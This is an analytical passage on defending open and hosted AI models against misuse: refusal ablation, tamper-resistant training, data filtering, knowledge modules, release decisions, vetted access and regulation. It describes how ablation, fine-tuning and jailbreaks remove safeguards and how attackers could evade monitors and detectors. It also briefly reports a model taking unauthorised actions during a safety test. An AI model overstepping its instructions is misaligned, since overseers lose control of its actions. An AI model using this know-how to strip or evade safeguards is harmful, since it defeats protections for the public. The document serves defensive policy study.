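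Brugere and colleagues combined safety, quality and knowledge into a single score from 0 to 1. INSEP averaged 0.80 over the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defence and 0.47 for no defence. Refusal aliases averaged 0.38 on the seven models with results, compared with 0.45 for the same models undefended. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the aliases, because Brugere and colleagues used each defence's published default settings, whereas Truong had chosen settings for each model.

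### Routes that remain open

Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against fine-tuning on harmful examples, or against an attacker who searches the defended model for a better direction instead of subtracting averages. The requests their attackers used also overlapped heavily with those used to train INSEP, although the team reports that the defence held against an attacker with entirely separate requests. They expect future attackers to look for refusal in more complicated patterns than a single direction.

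The most serious omission is fine-tuning, which is already cheap. Someone who can fine-tune a model loses little when ablation stops working. The defence would still hinder people who use ablation because it is easy, but only until one person fine-tuned the protected model and shared the result.

Hiding refusal may also weaken defenders' own monitors. Some monitors detect harmful requests by measuring the same component of the activations that ablation deletes, and INSEP trains the model to make that component uninformative. A developer who relied on such a monitor would have to build it another way. Brugere and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered activations escaped detectors while the model behaved as before.

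Progress has been uneven in models without special defences. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared five pairs of older and newer models after direction-based removal of refusal. The newer model's remaining refusal ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Protecting a model's refusals from tampering doesn't help if the model seldom refuses. When American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack simulated networks, according to NIST. The only way to make such a model less useful to attackers is to make it less capable.

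This also protects against ablation more completely. A model that refuses still has the knowledge it is withholding, and ablation makes that knowledge available. If the model never learned the material, removing its refusals makes it willing to answer but doesn't make its answers useful. In the last section's example, perfect ablation gave an attacker 12 successes per 100 requests. If missing knowledge cut s from 12% to 2% (the 2% is invented), the attacker would get only 2. Steering and jailbreaks have the same limit, since they too change what a model is willing to do.

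Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, describe this as the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it. They note that refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, and that even *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to forget, can leave traces from which the knowledge returns. Leaving the material out of the training data avoids having to remove the knowledge later.

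*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which was about 8% of the total. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skipped this step and discarded every flagged document. Filtering with both steps took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

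For safety, the researchers measured knowledge with questions about fairly harmless biology as a proxy for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their other abilities showed no measurable loss.

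The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtering held up more than ten times as well as defences added after training. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering also protects against accidents. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a leading defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by mistake.

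These were small models that had not learned to hold a conversation, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge better than the skill needed to use it. The filter also creates a hazard, because the discarded documents are a ready-made collection of the material the developer wanted to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release their collection.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

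A commercial developer, Moonshot, has since tried something similar on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise during development and traced the rise to security material in the general data used in a middle stage of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed security-related data from both but kept the general coding tasks.

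Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, on an internal test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released model solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

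The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But hacking ability had risen by 57.2 points since Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Someone who ablated the released model would still have a very capable hacking tool.

The timing of Moonshot's cuts is probably part of the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before the models had learned anything. K3.1 Pro, however, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Kimi's announcement, and Kimi K3 could already write some exploits. The remaining rise may also have come from general programming skill, since a model that gets better at understanding and debugging code can use the same skill to attack it.

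The comparison with other models is more favourable. Moonshot reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut model scored higher, so releasing it would have given attackers something better than DeepSeek's model, but the released version scored lower. On this test, the cuts may have removed most of the risk the model would have added beyond that of existing open models, while leaving most of its ability. This is close to Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what open-weight models can do in hacking. The argument weakens if every developer relies on a rival having already released something more dangerous, and it depends on a test that only Moonshot can run.

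### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer who wanted one model with virology and another without it would have to train both, which is very expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic.

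GRAM adds a small module for each kind of dual-use knowledge to every layer of the network, next to the large general part, or *core*. The layer's output is

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module always learns from the result, but the core's weights stay fixed for part of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes it. With four modules, a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models.

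The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never having trained the model on that subject, and the model's general performance hardly changed. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five combinations they compared would have taken five times as much computing. They found the same pattern at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

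The researchers measured knowledge by how well a model predicts text. Each score is the share of ordinary training needed to predict the text equally well. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. On one topic the model was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Much of what helps to predict any story is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that the model remembered 61% of the topic.

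GRAM also copes better than filtering with badly labelled data. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that filtering has to identify nearly all the relevant documents, because the model will learn from any that slip through. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the model scored 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM on the subjects it was supposed to lose. They suspect that once a module begins to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

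When such a model runs on a hosted service, users cannot reach the weights, so the developer only has to switch a module off. In an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module, because anyone who downloaded the model could switch it back on. A thief who copied the complete model from a company's servers would get every module. These cases are hypothetical for now. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

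### Where missing knowledge fails

Some harmful knowledge cannot be separated from useful knowledge. The understanding of viruses that helps people make vaccines overlaps with what a weapon-maker needs, and Kimi suggests that hacking overlaps even more with ordinary programming. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a model can sometimes infer harmful information from harmless data. A developer can remove more knowledge, but at some point the model becomes worse at legitimate tasks. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate such abilities cleanly.

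An attacker can also put knowledge back by training the model further. The 10,000 training steps in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which is not much for a determined group, and continuing longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be finding good material to train on. The fairly harmless collection of documents and questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. This difficulty offers less protection in fields where material is plentiful, such as computer security.

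There is less evidence that GRAM resists retraining. Attackers in its tests retrained the models on about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Recovering the missing ability became harder as the models grew, but the researchers used the same amount of retraining data at every size, so it was a smaller share of the total training data for larger models. A real attacker could use more data on a larger model. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover part of the missing ability, even from a filtered model.

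Finally, a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract along with each question, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

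It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. The researchers wrote the questions so that a layperson with the abstract could answer them easily, and they note that somebody who can search for dangerous information could usually read it without a model. The greater worry is a model that can search by itself and combine what it finds into something its user could not have worked out. These questions did not test that ability.

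Filtering also limits what a model knows much more than how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained by another group on data without toxic text were not consistently better at resisting later tampering. They speculate that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. Leaving out virology would therefore do nothing to stop someone from steering a model towards flattery or editing it to praise a politician.

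## Deciding what to publish and who gets access

No defence yet protects a released model against all four tools, so people who develop a new tool still have to decide how much of it to share. Most projects produce several things, and the researchers can decide separately whether to release each one.

### Listing what would be released

The first thing researchers might publish is the *finding*, a fact about models such as refusal's heavy dependence on one direction. The *method* is the equation or procedure that uses the finding, and the *software* carries it out for people who couldn't write the program themselves. Researchers may also have calculated *directions* for particular models, which saves the next user that work. Finally, there may be *altered weights*, a finished model that people can run without understanding the method.

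Publishing an insight, code or model weights helps different people. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. An insight helps people who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights help those who couldn't afford the training. Refusal ablation followed this pattern when hobbyists adopted it using other people's tools and tutorials.

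The next step is to answer the five questions for each item and estimate its marginal risk. One project can produce very different answers. Printing the equation for refusal ablation again gives attackers nothing, but a stripped copy of a powerful new model would save every downloader the trouble of making one. The researchers can then choose among five options:

| Option | When it makes sense | What ends the protection |
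|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Attackers already have something as good, or defenders gain much more | It offers none |
| Delay | Somebody will use the time for a particular repair | The release date |
| Partial publication | The missing part is expensive to recreate | Somebody recreates it |
| Vetted access | Few people need the item, and the owner can keep it on a server | A leak, a dishonest user or an open equivalent |
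| Withholding | Misuse could be catastrophic, and defenders could do little with the item | Another group's discovery |

An unsure group can start with a strict option and relax it later, though defenders go without the tool in the meantime. Partial publication often protects for less time than researchers hope. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without practical tools will often prompt other people to write them.

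### The case for openness

Because the methods were public, outside researchers were able to find many of the faults described in earlier sections. They found, for example, that steering that looks harmless can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and that lenient tests had made model editing look better than it was. This checking matters because a developer who relies on an unchecked safety tool may be worse off than one who knows they have none. Publishing a discovery can also bring more people to work on a defence, and it adds little risk if attackers would have made the same discovery anyway.

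Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had largely borrowed these arguments from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to show that holding it back was futile.

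In computer security, people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker privately and publish once a fix, or *patch*, is ready. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this tends to help defenders. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them without help.

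Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

### Why released weights weaken disclose-and-patch

The host of a model can fix it once for everybody, as with a website. Open-weight models are more like door locks, because each copy has to be fixed separately, but they are harder to protect. Software patches and better locks work because the potential victim controls the vulnerable copy or the door and wants it secured. Someone who uses ablation to remove a model's refusals controls the copy being attacked and has no wish to install a repair.

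A company that weakens its model's refusals by mistake, unlike an attacker who does so deliberately, will want to fix them. Publishing a finding about such accidents can therefore help even when the model's weights are public, although the same paper may also give an attacker an idea.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Much of their argument concerns the use of AI to deceive people. When they wrote, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Steering and ablation act directly on models, so this part of the argument applies to them only indirectly. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific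 progress, which could outweigh some additional misuse.

They treat rediscovery more strictly than most researchers do. If attackers would find something themselves, that counts in favour of publishing. But if another researcher would soon publish it, they think a group should ignore this and ask what rule it would want the whole field to follow. Suppose that ten groups could make the same discovery, and each has an independent 30% chance of publishing it within a year. If one group decides to hold back, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is

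1 − 0.7⁹ = 96%

If all ten hold back, it is zero. One group's restraint achieves little by itself, so restraint can work only if every group holds back anyway. The rule suits a field that can reach an agreement, but it is hard to follow for a group whose rivals have promised nothing, and it cannot help once the method is public.

### One model with and without safeguards

The main experiments with vetted access in 2026 have involved whole models with strong hacking skills. These experiments are still a useful guide for safety tools, because the developers had to decide whom to trust with a capability that both attackers and defenders want.

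On 9 June Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public received Fable 5, while a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies received Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

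Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to catch some harmless requests. It also began keeping all traffic, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to help it spot attacks the classifiers miss. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty produced no *universal jailbreak*, a technique that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

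For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relaxed the filters for approved defenders under what it calls an "identity and trust-based framework". *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that OpenAI added in August. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% without, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. So nearly all the refusals came from the model's training, and removing the filters gave vetted users almost nothing for this kind of work. (OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue mainly for more routine defence, which the test did not cover.)

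GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, but worse on a harder test of building exploits and on one that included writing reports. Daybreak Red therefore largely adds a greater willingness to help, which is also what ablation adds to an open-weight model. But OpenAI keeps the weights and can close an account. Applicants must prove their identity, make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring. From 1 September, individual users also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

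### The June order

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

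The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

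If that is right, this bypass added almost no risk. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and the company badly wanted its product back. The government could also have reasoned that if researchers had found a minor bypass within days, others might soon find a serious one. Still, it had not published a standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

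The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the resulting regulatory environment as ad hoc.

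Meanwhile, Z.ai had launched an open-weight competitor, GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that the rollout began on 13 June, the day after the order. *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* (Park, 2026) reports that Z.ai released the model on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter it freely. Park considers the timing deliberate, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the order existed, so the order can have affected only when the model came out and how much attention it got.

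Saxe argues that the government had restricted the wrong kind of model. Attackers who use a hosted model leave logs that may later expose their methods and targets, but nobody monitors a model that runs on private machines. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. But one security consultant told Axios that few attackers yet had the skill to use AI on a much larger scale.

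Saxe is right that defenders lost a closely watched model, but GLM-5.2 was no substitute for it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building. GLM-5.3 reached 54.4% two months later. Keeping the strongest hosted models from attackers can therefore still delay them, though at this pace perhaps only by months. Fable 5's classifiers were already keeping most of those abilities from the public in June, so the order probably delayed attackers less than the gap in scores suggests.

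### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai chose to release GLM-5.3 in full after a delay. It had trained the model to find software flaws, but wrote in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploiting flaws. The company announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Axios reports that only selected security partners could use the model during that time, in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects with a GLM model.

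Such a delay can give defenders a head start, but two weeks is short. If defenders needed eight weeks to fix half the flaws the model could find (a hypothetical rate), they would have fixed about 16% after two. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. By September, people were downloading it about 410,000 times a month from one site, which also listed 37 compressed versions.

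Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 41 test tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. That result is less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. Delaying the release for two weeks of testing was reasonable, but releasing the weights had lasting effects, and the tests could improve that decision only if Z.ai was prepared to cancel.

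### Tying knowledge to a user's credentials

Classifiers flag requests mainly based on their text, but a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same question. Suppose classifiers flagged 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 came from an attacker. Even if they caught every attacker, 399 of every 400 flagged sessions would come from innocent users. Looser classifiers would block fewer innocent people but miss more attackers.

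Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes to combine the subject of an answer with facts about the user that are hard to fake, such as their employer. The model would contain small modules of specialised knowledge, much like those in GRAM, the modular training method that Roland and colleagues tested. In GRAM, the operator decides which modules are on. In Wybitul's design, the model learns to open a module whenever it needs that knowledge:

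output = core(h) + g₁ · module₁(h) + g₂ · module₂(h) + …

Each g is a gate, which in the simplest case is 1 when the model opens the module and 0 otherwise. A program outside the model monitors the gates. When one opens, the program checks whether the user is authorised for that subject and blocks the answer if not. If module 1 held virology and module 2 cybersecurity, a hospital virologist could get answers that open only the first gate. A user with no credentials could still get any answer that opens neither.

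An ordinary monitor is often smaller than the model it watches, which an attacker can exploit, for example with coded text that only the larger model understands. In Wybitul's proposal, any use of a module by the model is detectable. Wybitul suggests requiring no checks for everyday subjects, and confirmation from an institution for advanced biology, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity. In borderline cases the model would continue its answer, but the host would log it and review it later.

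The design is theoretical, and nobody has shown that it works in a large model. The GRAM experiments partly support it by showing that specialised knowledge can collect in a module, but the operator controlled those modules, not the model. If some virology leaked into the core, the model could answer without opening the gate or triggering the check. Developers would also have to choose the restricted subjects before training. On an open-weight model, users could delete the check. Scientists without a recognised institution could lose access to knowledge they have good reasons to want.

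### A worked decision

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a university group finds a better way to calculate a direction for deception. The method requires access to a model's weights. Measuring the component along the direction detects 80 of every 100 deceptive answers, while the best public detector detects 60 with the same number of false alarms. Adding the direction makes a model deceive. In tests, a steered model misled people in 46 of every 100 conversations, compared with 40 for a model the group had fine-tuned to lie.

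Misuse is as easy as use, because the same direction can be used to detect lying or to make a model lie. An attacker needs an open-weight model and people willing to use the altered copy, who probably wouldn't notice the change. However, if the attacker built the change into the weights and shared them, anyone who downloaded the copy could check it with the new detector. Attackers can also make a model lie without the direction, by fine-tuning it or just instructing it to. Delaying publication for a long time would leave developers without a better detector for models already in use.

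The marginal gain for an attacker is therefore 6 deceptions per 100 conversations, and the gain for defenders is 20 more detections per 100 deceptive answers. To compare them, let A be the number of conversations that attackers hold with steered models, and D the number of deceptive answers from models that somebody monitors. If all deceptions are equally harmful and detection always stops them, publication reduces deception overall when

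0.20 × D > 0.06 × A, or A < 3.3 × D

This leaves out evasion. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can train a system against a published detector, and that the fake articles that got past Grover's detector were harder to recognise. If evasion cut the new detector's success from 80 to 65 per 100, defenders would gain only 5, and the condition would become A < 0.83 × D. In this example, evasion matters far more than the attackers' 6 extra deceptions. Evasion is a danger mainly where somebody is deliberately hiding the deception. If a model has accidentally learned to deceive, nobody is training it to beat this detector, although a developer who used the detector's score as a training target could do so unintentionally.

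The group cannot measure A or D, but it can still decide about each item. It should publish the finding and the method, including the cases where the detector fails, because other people need to check a tool that developers may rely on. Before publishing, it should give companies that host models 30 days' notice so they can set up the detector and make sure customers of any steering service cannot add the deception direction. Hosts should keep the directions for their own models secret to make evasion harder. Secrecy would help much less for open-weight models, since anyone with the published method could calculate the direction.

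The group should also release software that measures deception, but leave out the part that adds the direction. A competent programmer could quickly replace the missing part, but people who rely on ready-made tools might not, and the history of ablation suggests there are many of them. The deceptive test models should stay on the group's own server, where vetted researchers can question them and record their activations without copying the models.

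The decision would change if steered models had misled people in 80 of every 100 conversations. The attackers' gain would then be 40, and publication would help only when A was less than half of D, even without evasion. In that case, the group should give the method itself only to vetted researchers and hosts until somebody found a defence.

### Signs that an access scheme is failing

Defenders who qualify for a scheme may go elsewhere for help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's models because safeguards had stopped leading US models from helping, Axios reports. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) adds that models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Approval does not always get defenders the help they need. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had already reserved for vetted users, completed only 57.3% of the advanced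 requests in the company's test.

A rule may also depend on something the operator cannot check. The June order restricted access for foreigners, but Anthropic could not verify nationality, so it shut down access for everyone. Operators should test such checks before they need them.

If no approved user ever loses access, that suggests the operator is failing to notice stolen or misused accounts. For example, if each of 1,000 accounts has an independent 1 in 200 chance of theft or misuse in a year, the chance of a year with no incidents is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

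Restrictions can outlast their purpose. Once an open-weight model can do the same work as a restricted tool, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest people. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its four criteria are how far a technique takes a user beyond what widely available tools can do, how easily somebody could obtain it, how many different attacks it helps with, and how much effort it takes to use. The first two would also suit a regular review of any restricted tool.

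The list of approved users should be checked too, especially if it contains large companies and government partners but few independent researchers. Publishing the number of applications, the reasons for rejection and the waiting times would make such an imbalance easier to see. Letting rejected applicants appeal to somebody outside the company would also help them.

Finally, harm can occur even when every user is honest. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a highly trustworthy user. Checking users' identities doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, so OpenAI advises its vetted customers to run the models in isolation, state exactly which systems they may access, and have risky actions reviewed before the model takes them.

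## Rules for those who modify, host and sell models

Vetted access works only while one organisation holds the tool. Refusal ablation spread beyond that long ago, and no rule will be enforceable against everyone who uses it at home. But many people who want a model with its refusals removed download one from a *repository*, a website that stores models, or pay an *inference provider*, a company that runs models on its own machines and charges for the answers. There are far fewer of these businesses than users, and most operate openly.

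### Where Hugging Face draws the line

In July 2026, the repository Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. The number is a rough guide because uploaders choose their own tags, and it doesn't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them.

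Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This may not cover a general-purpose model whose safeguards have been removed. Such a model will write malicious code for anyone who asks, but whoever removed the safeguards may have designed it only to answer every request.

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Other stripped models by the same maker stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. The maker claims that this one refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people had labelled for cyberattacks also stayed up. The makers of one say they tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

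If the two GLM-5.3 copies behave alike, the removal mostly got rid of a name. Acting on names still has some merit because it doesn't require testing thousands of models. Leaving up the other models with similar labels is harder to defend.

Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model of its safeguards themselves, but he thinks distributing stripped models to everybody is a further step. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls them "censorship" and says the resulting model is just "an answering machine". He has a point, since models do refuse lawful political requests, and a criminal court had good reason to want a model that would discuss violence.

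*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot study by Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, which sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. The two models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But the models as a group, nearly all with their safeguards in place, fully refused only 57%, so removing safeguards increases compliance less than those two figures suggest.

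Arditi, whose group traced refusal to a single direction in 2024, told Transformer that he feels "a bit torn" about models stripped of refusal. His group had argued that publishing the method would add no new risk. The argument about determined attackers doesn't settle the separate question of whether a popular website should host thousands of models that have already been stripped.

### Selling access to a stripped model

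On 31 August 2026 a Palo Alto start-up launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, which customers could soon use through a web browser or connect to their own software. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company promises AI that "doesn't say no". Others had already sold such models. Fame Systems notes that GLM-5.3's licence allows commercial reuse and that the business depends mainly on hosting.

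Hosting matters because few people own machines that can run the largest models. Hadley calls size a logistics barrier, which disappears once someone with the right hardware offers the model as a service.

Anthropic's tests give an idea of what customers are buying. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on three public tests of refusal, while a copy Anthropic had ablated scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Ablation did not significantly reduce the model's capabilities. It was also one of the "simple techniques" that got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The 100% may be the result for ablation itself. If so, attackers who don't use ablation would succeed less often, and would gain more from a ready-made stripped copy than a 100% baseline implies.

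The company says it serves people who do offensive security work, red teaming and AI agent testing. In October it added a cheaper model for "product owners and defenders". According to SC Media, its co-founder argues that defenders have to imitate bad actors to keep up with them. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model.

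After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2 because it needed a model that would not refuse. The Stack quotes the team's complaint that the safeguards of American models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which is good evidence that defenders need models they control. It is weaker evidence that they need models with the safeguards removed, because the team apparently used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it.

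Critics think the company is reckless. The AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compares stripped models to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them to do harm. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, is alarmed that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright reports that in tests by the news site TechCrunch, the service agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in a browser and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. A security team might have a use for the password-stealing code, but growing a pathogen has nothing to do with defending computers.

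A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and customers can add their own filters. SC Media reports that the company was also working on preventing violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Since the company can block those two subjects, it could presumably block questions about pathogens too, so its decision to answer them looks commercial rather than technical.

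### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. If the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning roughly that it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, the provider must assess and reduce that risk, even if it publishes the model's weights.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines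 published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Ablation comes nowhere near it. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose somebody measures the activations of a model with 70 billion weights on 1,000 requests of 100 tokens each:

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁵ = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 200 million times as much. Trying out many candidate directions and testing the results would multiply the compute, but by far less than that, and none of this work is, strictly speaking, training.

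The amount of compute used to modify a model is a reasonable proxy for the abilities the modification adds, because new abilities usually take a lot of training, but a poor proxy for the safeguards it removes. A fine-tuning run large enough to cross a compute threshold might leave every safeguard in place, while ablation can remove a model's refusals entirely for a few dollars.

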